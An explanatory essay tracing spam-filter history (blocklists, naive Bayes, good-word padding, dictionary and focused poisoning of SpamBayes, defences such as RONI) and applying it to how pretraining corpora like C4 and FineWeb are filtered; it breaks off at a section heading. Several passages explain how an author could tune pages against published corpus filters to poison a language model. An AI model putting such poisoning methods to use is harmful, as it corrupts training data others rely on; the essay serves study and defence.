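# What the history of spam filtering predicts for cleaning AI training data

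## How inboxes and training corpora are filtered

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive that has published snapshots of websites since 2007. Much of the web is poor training material, such as menus, error messages, gibberish, and paragraphs repeated thousands of times. So the people who build corpora run filters, programs that keep some pages and drop the rest.

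Email providers had a similar sorting job much earlier, with the large difference that the people sending the junk wanted it to get through. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2006) includes this in its definition of spam, which is unwanted communication sent indiscriminately, "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery". Legitimate mail is called ham. Spammers and filter builders have been adapting to each other for more than twenty years. Corpus filters are newer, and most of the text they have sorted was written by people who didn't know the filters existed.

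### Email: from rules to word statistics to many signals

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of the network addresses that had sent them spam, and other administrators wanted it. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes how Rand and Vixie started distributing the list through the DNS, the internet's system for looking up names and addresses, and how other people soon set up their own lists. A mail server that uses such a blocklist looks up each machine that connects to it and rejects any on the list before any of the message has arrived. Some servers instead use a listing as one input to an overall score.

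Other filters of the period checked the message itself against hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules, as he described in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). One rule, which flagged any message containing the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his other mail. But as he made the rules stricter to catch the last few percent of spam, he lost more innocent mail.

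Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, had already described the problems with hand-written rules. Users needed the skill to write good rules and had to keep rewriting them as junk changed. Rules also gave only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence. The researchers instead built a filter that learned from mail someone had already sorted. They took 1,789 real messages, trained the filter on the first 1,538 to arrive and tested it on the remaining 251. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it labelled junk was junk. Adding about 35 telltale phrases (such as "FREE!") and about 20 other facts about each message, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, raised those figures to 98.3% and 100%. Nearly all of the gain came from the other facts, most of which had little to do with wording. A perfect score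 on 251 messages is weak evidence, but the finding that these other facts helped much more than the phrases held up.

Graham's own learning filter, trained on about 4,000 spams and 4,000 other messages, missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and lost no legitimate mail. He later told an interviewer for USENIX, the computing association, that he had not invented the idea, only a variant that worked well and was easy to build. His figures come from his inbox alone. He wanted each person's filter to learn from their own mail so that a spammer could not tune one message to beat them all.

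The big providers eventually combined all of these methods. *Spam does not bring us joy* (Kumaran, 2019), written by a Gmail product manager, describes machine learning running alongside rules, thousands of potential signals per email, and some tailoring to each user. Kumaran's undated explainer, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, names some of those signals: the sender's network address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users mark as spam. Google says it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Kumaran gives no matching figure for legitimate email wrongly filtered out.

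### Corpora: votes, rules and classifiers

OpenAI used Reddit votes to select web pages for GPT-2's training data. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), the corpus, WebText, included only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, net upvotes). Reddit users had cast those votes for their own reasons, not to select training data.

Votes cover only a sliver of the web. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, started from a whole month of Common Crawl and cleaned it with heuristic filters, which is to say hand-written rules. They named the result C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. The rules were blunt:

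- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Drop any line containing the word "Javascript", since most such lines are browser warnings.
- Drop any page with fewer than five sentences, with the dummy text "lorem ipsum", or with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code).
- Drop any page containing a word from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
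- Where the same three sentences in a row turn up more than once, keep one copy.
- Drop any page that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English.

Some of these filtering methods do not work for every corpus. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that builders of a multilingual corpus cannot require English punctuation.

For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without its blocked-word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, about 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 21%. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens each, against about 430 for the pages that stayed, which makes sense because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The list also removed a disproportionate share of text in African American English and of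 text discussing LGBTQ+ identities.

OpenAI also used Common Crawl for GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept pages according to their similarity to reference collections the team already trusted, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The team still did not fully trust the pages it kept, and training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl. For its Gopher model, DeepMind relied on rules. It removed explicit pages with Google's SafeSearch, then filtered the rest using simple measurements of how many words a document has, whether common words like "the" appear in it, and how much of it repeats.

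### One page through a pipeline of 2024

Companies often treat their current filtering methods as trade secrets, so the open corpora give the clearest view of filtering. Penedo and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Suppose one of the pages is a home baker's sourdough post, with 12 short ingredient lines ("500 g strong white flour") and 18 longer lines of instructions, each ending in a full stop.

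**Crawl and extraction.** Common Crawl fetches the page and stores the raw HTML. An extraction tool then removes the menu and other boilerplate, leaving the post. Common Crawl also offers text versions, but models trained on those did worse because they keep too much of the boilerplate.

**Address and language.** The pipeline checks the page's web address against a blocklist of adult sites. A small classifier then scores the page's language, and the page must score at least 0.65 for English, a much looser threshold than C4's.

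The sourdough post passes Gopher's rules because it is long enough and not repetitive. Across all 96 snapshots, about 36 trillion tokens remain at this point.

**Deduplication.** Suppose a recipe site has copied the post with light edits. To find such pairs, FineWeb uses a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into every run of five consecutive words, turns each run into a number with a hash function, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents end up with the same smallest number equals the share *s* of their runs that they have in common. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of a match is therefore

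1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5% for documents that share half their runs, 77% at three quarters, and over 99.9% at nine tenths. One copy survives, picked at random. It may not be the baker's.

Removing more duplicates did not improve the data. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all the snapshots together, starting from the newest, the oldest ones lost up to 90% of their text. In one snapshot from 2013, the surviving tenth was worse than the text they had removed, with more ads and incoherent lists of keywords. A page from 2013 survived only if no later snapshot contained a close copy, and junk presumably disappears from the web faster than good writing does. The team went back to deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

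C4's punctuation rule, which deletes lines that don't end in punctuation, would have removed all 12 ingredient lines from the sourdough post and left instructions without quantities. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule improved one benchmark score more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed around 30% of all tokens, so they left it out of FineWeb and wrote rules that remove less text. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. It keeps the sourdough post, whose figures are 60%, 0% and 40%. If the post had contained only a title, the ingredients and three sentences of method, 13 of its 16 lines would have been short, and FineWeb would have dropped it.

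**Quality classifier.** FineWeb stops before this stage, at 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version, adds a small model that scores each page for educational value, and keeps 1.3 trillion. This stage can remove a larger share of its input than any earlier one. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started from 200 billion documents. Heuristic filters, including the language check, left 19.9% of them, deduplication left 13.7%, and the classifier left 1.4%, so the classifier discarded about nine in ten of the documents that reached it.

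Penedo and colleagues chose their rules by training pairs of small models on differently filtered text and comparing benchmark scores. They began with more than 50 statistics, turned those into 16 candidate rules, and kept the three that helped most. Together the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. This is a sensible way to pick a filter, but it tests the corpus as a whole, and nobody judges whether an individual page, such as the sourdough post, is good or bad.

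### Two kinds of error

A filter can fail by removing a good item, like the baker's shorter post (a *false positive*), or by letting a bad one through (a *false negative*). Most filters give each item a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for removal. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The table uses an invented inbox of 100 legitimate messages (ham) and 100 spam messages, with a filter that estimates the probability that each message is spam. The last three columns show the total damage, counting each delivered spam message as 1 and each lost ham message as 1, 10 or 999.

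| Delete if probability is above | Ham lost | Spam delivered | Damage at 1:1 | Damage at 10:1 | Damage at 999:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 62 | 5,996 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 1,008 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The best threshold for deleting a message depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to deliver spam. If it is *c* times as bad, the filter should delete a message when the probability that it is spam exceeds *c*/(*c* + 1). Graham thought losing legitimate mail was about ten times as bad and set his threshold at 90%. Sahami and colleagues chose 99.9%, which implies that it is 999 times as bad, though they warned that their filter's probabilities were not very accurate.

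Corpus builders are more willing to lose good material. The web has plenty of other good pages, so they can use a filter that discards most of its input, as long as enough text remains to train on. They also hear much less about their mistakes. An email user can search the spam folder and report an error, but the baker will never learn that the post was dropped. No one showed whose writing C4's word list had removed until outside researchers examined the discarded text two years later.

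### Evasion and poisoning

The errors described so far are accidental. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies deliberate attacks along three lines, using a program that detects network intruders as its running example.

Attacks on a filter differ in their influence on training, the kind of harm they do, and how specific they are. A *causative* attack changes the data from which the filter learns. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and probes the finished filter, or studies it offline, to find something it lets through. An *integrity* attack gets bad items accepted, while an *availability* attack makes the filter accept so many bad items and reject so many good ones that people stop using it. An attack's target can range from one particular item to anything at all.

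A spammer who rewords a message until a fixed filter accepts it is carrying out an exploratory integrity attack, commonly called *evasion*. Sending messages so that the filter learns to misclassify mail is a causative attack, commonly called *poisoning*.

In email it is usually clear whether an attacker is evading the filter or poisoning the data it learns from. The two are harder to separate in a training corpus because there are two learners, the filter and the language model that trains on whatever the filter keeps. Someone who plants a page on the web has to evade the filter in order to poison the model. The planted page reaches its target once it is in the corpus, whereas a spam message that gets past the filter still has to fool a person.

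Barreno and colleagues also advised defenders to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, and noted that anyone with access to a public filter can test items against it beforehand. Both points hold for open corpora. Hugging Face has published FineWeb's code and thresholds, so an author could run a page through the same rules and adjust it until it passed. The large companies' private filtering recipes are harder to test against.

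Graham held that anyone proposing a spam filter must be able to say how well it would do against spammers who knew exactly how it worked. Corpus builders have mostly not had to answer that question. Raffel and colleagues wrote their rules to remove menus, error messages and placeholder text. A menu fails the punctuation rule only because nobody had a reason to end it with a full stop. The rules may not work as well on pages written to pass them.

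## Word-counting spam filters and the padding that beat them

Many of the learning filters of the early 2000s scored mail with a method called naive Bayes, which Sahami and colleagues had applied to junk mail in 1998. For each word in its training mail, the filter works out a likelihood ratio, which is the share of spam messages that contain the word divided by the share of ham messages that contain it. A word with a ratio of 20 is 20 times as common in spam as in ham, and a word with a ratio of 1/4 is four times as common in ham as in spam. When a new message arrives, the filter multiplies the ratios of its words together:

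odds of spam = prior odds × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

The prior odds are the number of spam messages per ham message in incoming mail. Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence. In real mail, a message that contains "mortgage" is more likely to also contain "rate", and the method ignores this.

Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the prior odds are 1, and a message contains two spam words with ratios of 20 and 10. The odds that it is spam are 1 × 20 × 10, or 200 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. Now the sender adds five good words, each with a ratio of 1/4. They multiply the odds by 1/1,024, which lowers the odds to about 0.2 and the probability of spam to about 16%. A filter that blocks mail above 90%, as Graham's did, would now deliver the message with its sales pitch unchanged, and would have done so after only three good words.

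Filter builders usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Each word then has a weight, positive for spam words and negative for good ones, and the filter blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. A filter of this kind is a linear classifier. A good word lowers the total by the same amount wherever it appears, even in a block of unrelated words underneath the sales pitch. (Some of the classifiers that now select training text add up words in much the same way.)

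Graham saw this happen by accident. His filter used only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from neutral. One of the few spams that got through contained "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", all typical of a programmer's mail, as well as "Morris", the name of a friend. He took comfort that the same message probably would not have got past anyone else's filter. To do this on purpose, a spammer had to work out which words counted as good in other people's filters.

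### Guessing the good words

A good-word attack adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message. The simplest version adds random words from a dictionary. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) compared this with adding common English words. Wittel and Wu made thousands of copies of one very short spam, an advertisement for a spyware remover, and added between 10 and 400 words to each. They ran the copies through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

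SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, ham (legitimate mail) and unsure. With 100 common words added, it classified 943 of 1,000 spam copies as ham and was unsure about the other 57. With 100 dictionary words instead, it classified none as ham but was unsure about 978. Adding 200 common words got every copy through, while adding 400 dictionary words got only 858 through. After SpamBayes was trained on the original, unpadded spam, 100 common words got 735 copies through instead of 943, but 200 still got every copy through.

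CRM114 caught every copy in both tests. Adding common words even tended to raise the spam score it assigned, perhaps because some of them formed sequences that it associated with spam. Wittel and Wu tested only one message, so their results are weak evidence about spam in general, but they show that padding that defeats one filter can fail completely against another.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, ran a much larger test. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, better known today as logistic regression. Both methods give each word a weight, but maximum entropy chooses all the weights together to separate spam from ham as well as possible. Lowd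 and Meek set both filters to block 10% of ham, a high figure that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes did.

They then estimated how many added words it would take to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so much spam already contained random words that an average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. Adding common English words helped, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them.

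Choosing words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. Spammers can get both kinds of text for free. Using a public archive of spam and a collection of Reuters news stories from 1987, Lowd and Meek needed only 112 words against naive Bayes. Against maximum entropy, they needed 735 words with the Reuters stories, but only 149 with a list based on messages from USENET, an early network of discussion groups.

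### Testing words against the filter

Such guesswork misses words that are good for reasons no outsider could know. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free filter POPFile, found such words by experiment in early 2004. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy, and trained a second, "evil" filter on what got through. His post to a Python mailing list, *spam classification breaker* (Graham-Cumming, 2004), described a method that took less effort. He collected the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the public web. About 40% of them were strong good words for his filter, but this worked less well than sending test messages.

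The words found using the 10,000 messages included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In the same discussion, *spam classification breaker*, the programmer Tim Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott.

An attacker learns very little from sending random batches of words if the filter blocks every one. Lowd and Meek got around this by first finding a message that the filter only just blocks. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, then changes the first into the second a word at a time, submitting each version until one is blocked. That version differs by a single word from one the filter accepts. The attacker then adds dictionary words to it, one per test, and any word that gets it accepted is a good word.

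A slower version of the attack also identifies the strongest good words. The attacker adds both a good word and a spam word to a message, and if it still gets through, the good word outweighs the spam word. The table compares the best results from the guessing methods with those from the two kinds of testing.

| Attack | Words to pass naive Bayes | Test messages | Words to pass maximum entropy | Test messages |
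|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898 | 0 | 845 | 0 |
| Words common in English and rare in spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Maximum entropy was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail but far easier to beat by testing. It relied heavily on a small number of words. Its strongest good feature provided 63% of the score change needed to get a typical blocked spam through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stricter limit on large weights. Attackers then had to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

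Sending 60,000 test messages is worthwhile only if the filter protects enough people. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 tests would be reasonable to get 10 million emails delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

### The cheapest disguise for one message

A list of good words can disguise any number of spams. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, also studied how to disguise one particular message with as few changes as possible, counting each word added to or removed from the ideal sales pitch as a change. The attacker starts with one accepted message and one blocked message, and can submit any others to see whether the filter blocks them. They asked mathematically whether the attacker can find a disguise with few changes without the number of tests growing unmanageably as the vocabulary grows.

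For linear classifiers the attacker can. If the features are quantities that vary smoothly, one change is enough. The attacker finds the feature that moves the score most for its cost and changes only that. Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or it doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the vocabulary grows. But the attacker doesn't need to understand the whole filter, and a simple procedure always finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes:

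1. Start from the accepted message, treating it as the spam plus a long list of changes.
2. Undo any change that turns out to be unnecessary.
3. Replace any two changes with a single new one, if the message still gets through.
4. Repeat until neither step works.

To see why, suppose that the cheapest disguise has *m* changes and the attacker is stuck with more than 2*m*. Let *G* be the amount by which a disguise has to lower the spam's score. The *m* changes in the cheapest disguise lower it by at least *G* between them, so the strongest of them lowers it by at least *G*/*m*. If the attacker leaves out any one change, the rest must fall short of *G*, or step 2 would have removed that change. At least 2*m* changes remain, enough for *m* pairs, so some pair must lower the score by less than *G*/*m*. The attacker could swap that pair for the strongest change in the cheapest disguise and still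 get through, which contradicts the assumption that the attacker was stuck. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two disguises have in common.)

Lowd and Meek tried this on their Hotmail filters with one spam and a dictionary of 23,000 words. The median disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. At least half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum, and none was more than 50% above it. The procedure took a median of 261,000 tests against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Trying only the 1,000 most common words cut the tests to about 25,000 and 10,000, but raised the median disguise to 34 and 12 changes.

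In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the attack could not start because no change to the words in the body changed the filter's classification. All of these results also assume the filter stays the same while the attacker tests it.

### Retraining, and filtering as a game

Lowd and Meek considered three defences against good-word attacks. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in paragraphs copied from the web, or use a language model to write sentences around them. A filter could misclassify some messages at random to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer could repeat each test and average the results, and the filter would make more mistakes on ordinary mail. The third defence, frequent retraining, was the only one they found effective.

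For this experiment they padded spam with up to 100 words from lists they had found by testing. With the padding, naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the list, and maximum entropy blocked more than 99% less. They then retrained each filter on 5,000 recent messages, including padded spam, and gave these extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attack, whether or not the new spam was padded.

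Once spammers overuse a good word, a retrained filter stops treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers can then look for new words, so the outcome depends on whether they find them faster than the filter is retrained. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster. Retraining also gives spammers another way to attack, because they can send mail meant to corrupt the examples that the filter learns from.

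In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to build a filter that accounts for how spammers will adapt to it. They treated filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, most of all from blocking legitimate email. The spammer gains when a spam gets through and loses a little with each change made to it. Against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer's best move is to find the changes that get the message accepted with the smallest loss, and to make them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from delivery.

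A filter that knows this can work backwards. For each incoming message *x*′, it considers every spam *x* that the spammer would have turned into *x*′ and adds up how common those spams are:

P(*x*′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(*x* | spam) over every *x* that the spammer would turn into *x*′

The sum includes *x*′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. Some messages barely pass as ham and would fail without a few of their strongest good words. An ordinary filter delivers these messages, but the adversary-aware filter treats them as suspicious because a rational spammer's padded mail looks the same.

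Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spams. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. In a harder version of the game, the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spams, and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

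These gains are large, but they assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the filter has an exact model of how the spammer chooses words, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take repeated turns, with the spammer adding words each time, the game never stabilized. The spammer used the best good words, so the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped them, they became good words again, and the spammer went back to them.

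### Scoring the parts of a message separately

Padding works because good words in one part of a message cancel out spam words in another. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) proposes a defense that splits each message into parts and treats it as spam if any part looks like spam. The simplest method cuts the message in half. Another, called split-term, sorts the words into three groups (typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral) and scores each group separately. The good words end up in their own group, so they can't hide the spam words.

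They divided 36,674 messages into eleven batches by date, trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. They added good words to a random half of the spam in the test batches, and set each filter so that 90% of the mail it blocked was spam. The table shows the share of spam the filters caught.

| Filter | No padding | 500 good words in half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
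| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Only half of the spam contained padding, so a filter that catches 50% of spam misses about as many messages as the attacker padded. A filter that cut messages in half did a little better, but spreading the good words through the text, with three before and after every six words of spam, lowered its catch rate to 50.6%.

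Split-term held up far better against padding but caught slightly less unpadded spam. Jorgensen and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who had perfect knowledge of the training mail and the 500 words the filter used, and who put all the good ones into every spam. Split-term caught 74% of that spam, and about a quarter of the mail it blocked was legitimate. The researchers considered every filter in that test defeated for practical purposes.

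A more drastic defence is to ignore good words. Jorgensen and colleagues trained a logistic regression filter on spam words only. Padding had no effect on it, but the filter never caught more than about 72% of the spam. Filters need good words to distinguish a scam from an innocent message that mentions money.

Jorgensen and colleagues also repeated the retraining experiment. After they added 10 good words to half of the spam in the training batches, the ordinary filters recovered most of what they had lost. With 30 or more words, the padding began to make spam easier to catch. But the attacker drew the padding for the training and test mail from the same list of 1,000 words. They warned that retraining works only when new spam contains the same good words as the old.

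### Misspellings and pictures

Spammers could also hide the spam words. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* gives the examples "V1agra" and "V i a g r a", which most people can read but a simple word filter may miss. Graham's filter gave any new word a spam probability of 40%, slightly on the innocent side, so a new misspelling had a brief advantage. Once users had marked a few of these messages as spam, the misspelling became stronger evidence than the original word, because hardly anyone writes it in legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming's *Novelty, Trends and Questions* shows another trick, using an HTML table to assemble readable text from scattered fragments.

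Image spam put the whole sales pitch inside a picture, where word-counting filters couldn't read it. Some filters recognised known pictures by their hash, a short code calculated from the file, so spammers added random pixels to give every copy a different hash. Other filters used software that reads text in images. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes spammers responding with fonts that this software couldn't read, then apparently giving up on them, presumably because people couldn't read them either. By August 2006 spammers were sending animated images. According to IBM, more than 40% of spam had an image attached in the winter of 2006–07, but image spam had almost stopped by the following summer and made only two short comebacks, in 2008 and 2009.

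Zdziarski (2008) wrote in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that he and other filter authors had expected learning filters to deal with spammers' tricks for them, but had ended up in the "cat and mouse game" they thought they had avoided.

### How spammers got their feedback

The strongest attacks in these experiments needed thousands of verdicts from the target filter, but in practice senders don't see a filter's verdicts. Wittel and Wu listed two ways a spammer could get feedback. The spammer could open an account behind the filter and see what arrived, or put a web bug in each message, a tiny image that loads from the spammer's server when someone opens the mail. A web bug is weak evidence that a message passed the filter, because it shows only that something opened the message, which might have been in a spam folder.

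Spammers get much better feedback by testing messages on their own accounts, but this helps only if other people share the same filter. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody because each Hotmail user had labelled too few messages for a personal one, so a word list that beat it would have worked on every mailbox. Against the personal filters that Graham recommended, a spammer would have to test each target separately, which makes little sense for someone sending millions of messages.

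Large spam operations could test their messages on a filter they ran themselves instead of on their targets' filters. For *The Underground Economy of Spam* (2011), Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained 16 servers that belonged to the operators of Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers that at its peak sent nearly half of the world's spam. Each server that controlled the network ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter. When a customer wrote a new spam template, the system automatically ran it through SpamAssassin, and the customer could revise it until it passed, without sending any email. Passing SpamAssassin did not guarantee passing Hotmail's or Gmail's filter, but Cutwail also got some feedback from real targets, because 3.5% of mail servers reported to its machines that they had flagged the content as spam.

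## Corrupting the examples a spam filter learns from

Spammers write much of the mail that a spam filter learns from. In a 2004 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that learning filters are "trained by the bad guys". Boing Boing (2004) shared the post. Felten explained that a spammer could put an innocent word in a large batch of spam. Users would mark the messages as spam, and the filter would then block later mail containing the word. He expected this to work badly on words that a user already saw often in legitimate mail, and better on a word that was about to become common, such as "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film.

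### How SpamBayes learns

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried this on SpamBayes, one of the two filters that Wittel and Wu had tested with padded messages. SpamBayes learns from mail that somebody has labelled spam or ham, and gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of ham with the word)

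A word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail scores 0.5. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, so that one or two messages can't determine a word's score.

To classify a new message, the filter takes up to 150 words with scores far from 0.5 and runs two statistical tests on them, one for signs of spam and one for signs of ham. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1 for the whole message, and a message with strong signs of both scores near the middle. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure". Marking legitimate mail as unsure is nearly as bad as marking it as spam, since the user may have to search another folder to find it.

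Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that trains one filter on everybody's mail and retrains it every week or so. They let the attacker write the body of an email but not its headers, and assumed that every attack email would enter the training data labelled as spam. This happens automatically if the organisation trains on all its mail. A person sorting the training mail by hand would also label the attack emails as spam, because they are spam, so the attack works even though every label is correct.

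### A dictionary in every email

In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing as many ordinary words as possible. Once the filter has trained on them, those words look more typical of spam, and legitimate mail that uses them starts to look like spam too. In SpamBayes, adding one word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, so adding more words always helps the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would ideally send every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with a spelling dictionary of 98,568 English words, and with the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts, which included slang and misspellings.

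The table uses invented word counts to show how 101 emails added by an attacker can affect a filter trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. Each added email contains all three words in the table.

| Word | Ham containing it | Other spam containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| invoice | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| reimburse | 10 | 0 | near 0 | 0.91 |

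The 101 emails make up 1% of the mail but 2% of the spam. The filter will therefore treat a word that hardly ever appears in other spam as a sign of spam if fewer than about 2% of legitimate messages contain it. Most words are that rare. "Meeting" doesn't become a sign of spam because so many legitimate messages contain it, as Felten had expected.

The real experiment used a training set of the same size, drawn from a public collection based on the Enron email archive. With 101 attack emails, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage, but Nelson and colleagues judged that either version would give most users no reason to keep the filter on. That would help a spammer, because people who turn off their filter see all of the spam.

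The attack is larger than the 1% figure suggests. When emails from the Usenet version made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so an administrator who looked at message sizes would almost certainly notice them.

### Hiding one expected message

The focused attack is meant to keep one particular email out of the inbox. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a buyer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the buyer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees, and the buyer's filter learns to treat those names as signs of spam.

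They tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and 300 attack emails. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Partial guesses work because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

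This attack needed 300 emails, or 6% of 5,000, a much larger share of the mail than the dictionary attack needed. When the attacker sent 100 emails and guessed half of the words in the target email, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

The wording of some emails is easy to guess because they follow a template. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, 2017) describes how an attacker could use this against online elections. The Helios voting system emails voters a standard invitation containing the credentials they need to vote. An attacker could fill spam with words from that invitation, and if a voter's filter then hid the real one, the voter would be unable to vote.

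### Two defences and their costs

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter trains on it. RONI picks 20 training messages at random, trains one filter on them and another on them plus the new email, and compares both on 50 other messages. It does this five times and averages the results. If the new email causes too many extra mistakes, RONI leaves it out of the training data.

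In such a small training set, a single email containing a whole dictionary does obvious damage. Each dictionary email reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those figures caught every attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spams in the test.

RONI's main drawback is that it has to train and test the filter repeatedly for every email. An attacker could also presumably stay under the threshold by sending more emails with fewer words in each. RONI could not detect focused attacks, because they target a message that hasn't arrived yet and so isn't among the 50 used for testing.

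The second defence lets the filter train on the attack emails but adjusts its thresholds afterwards. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so ham may still score lower than spam. The filter trains on half of its mail, scores the other half, and picks new thresholds that best separate ham from spam. With this defence, SpamBayes never classified ham as spam at any level of attack, and it was unsure about only a moderate amount of ham. But it became unsure about almost all of the spam, even when attack emails were only 1% of the mail, so the user would have to sort the spam by hand.

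### Did spammers poison personal filters?

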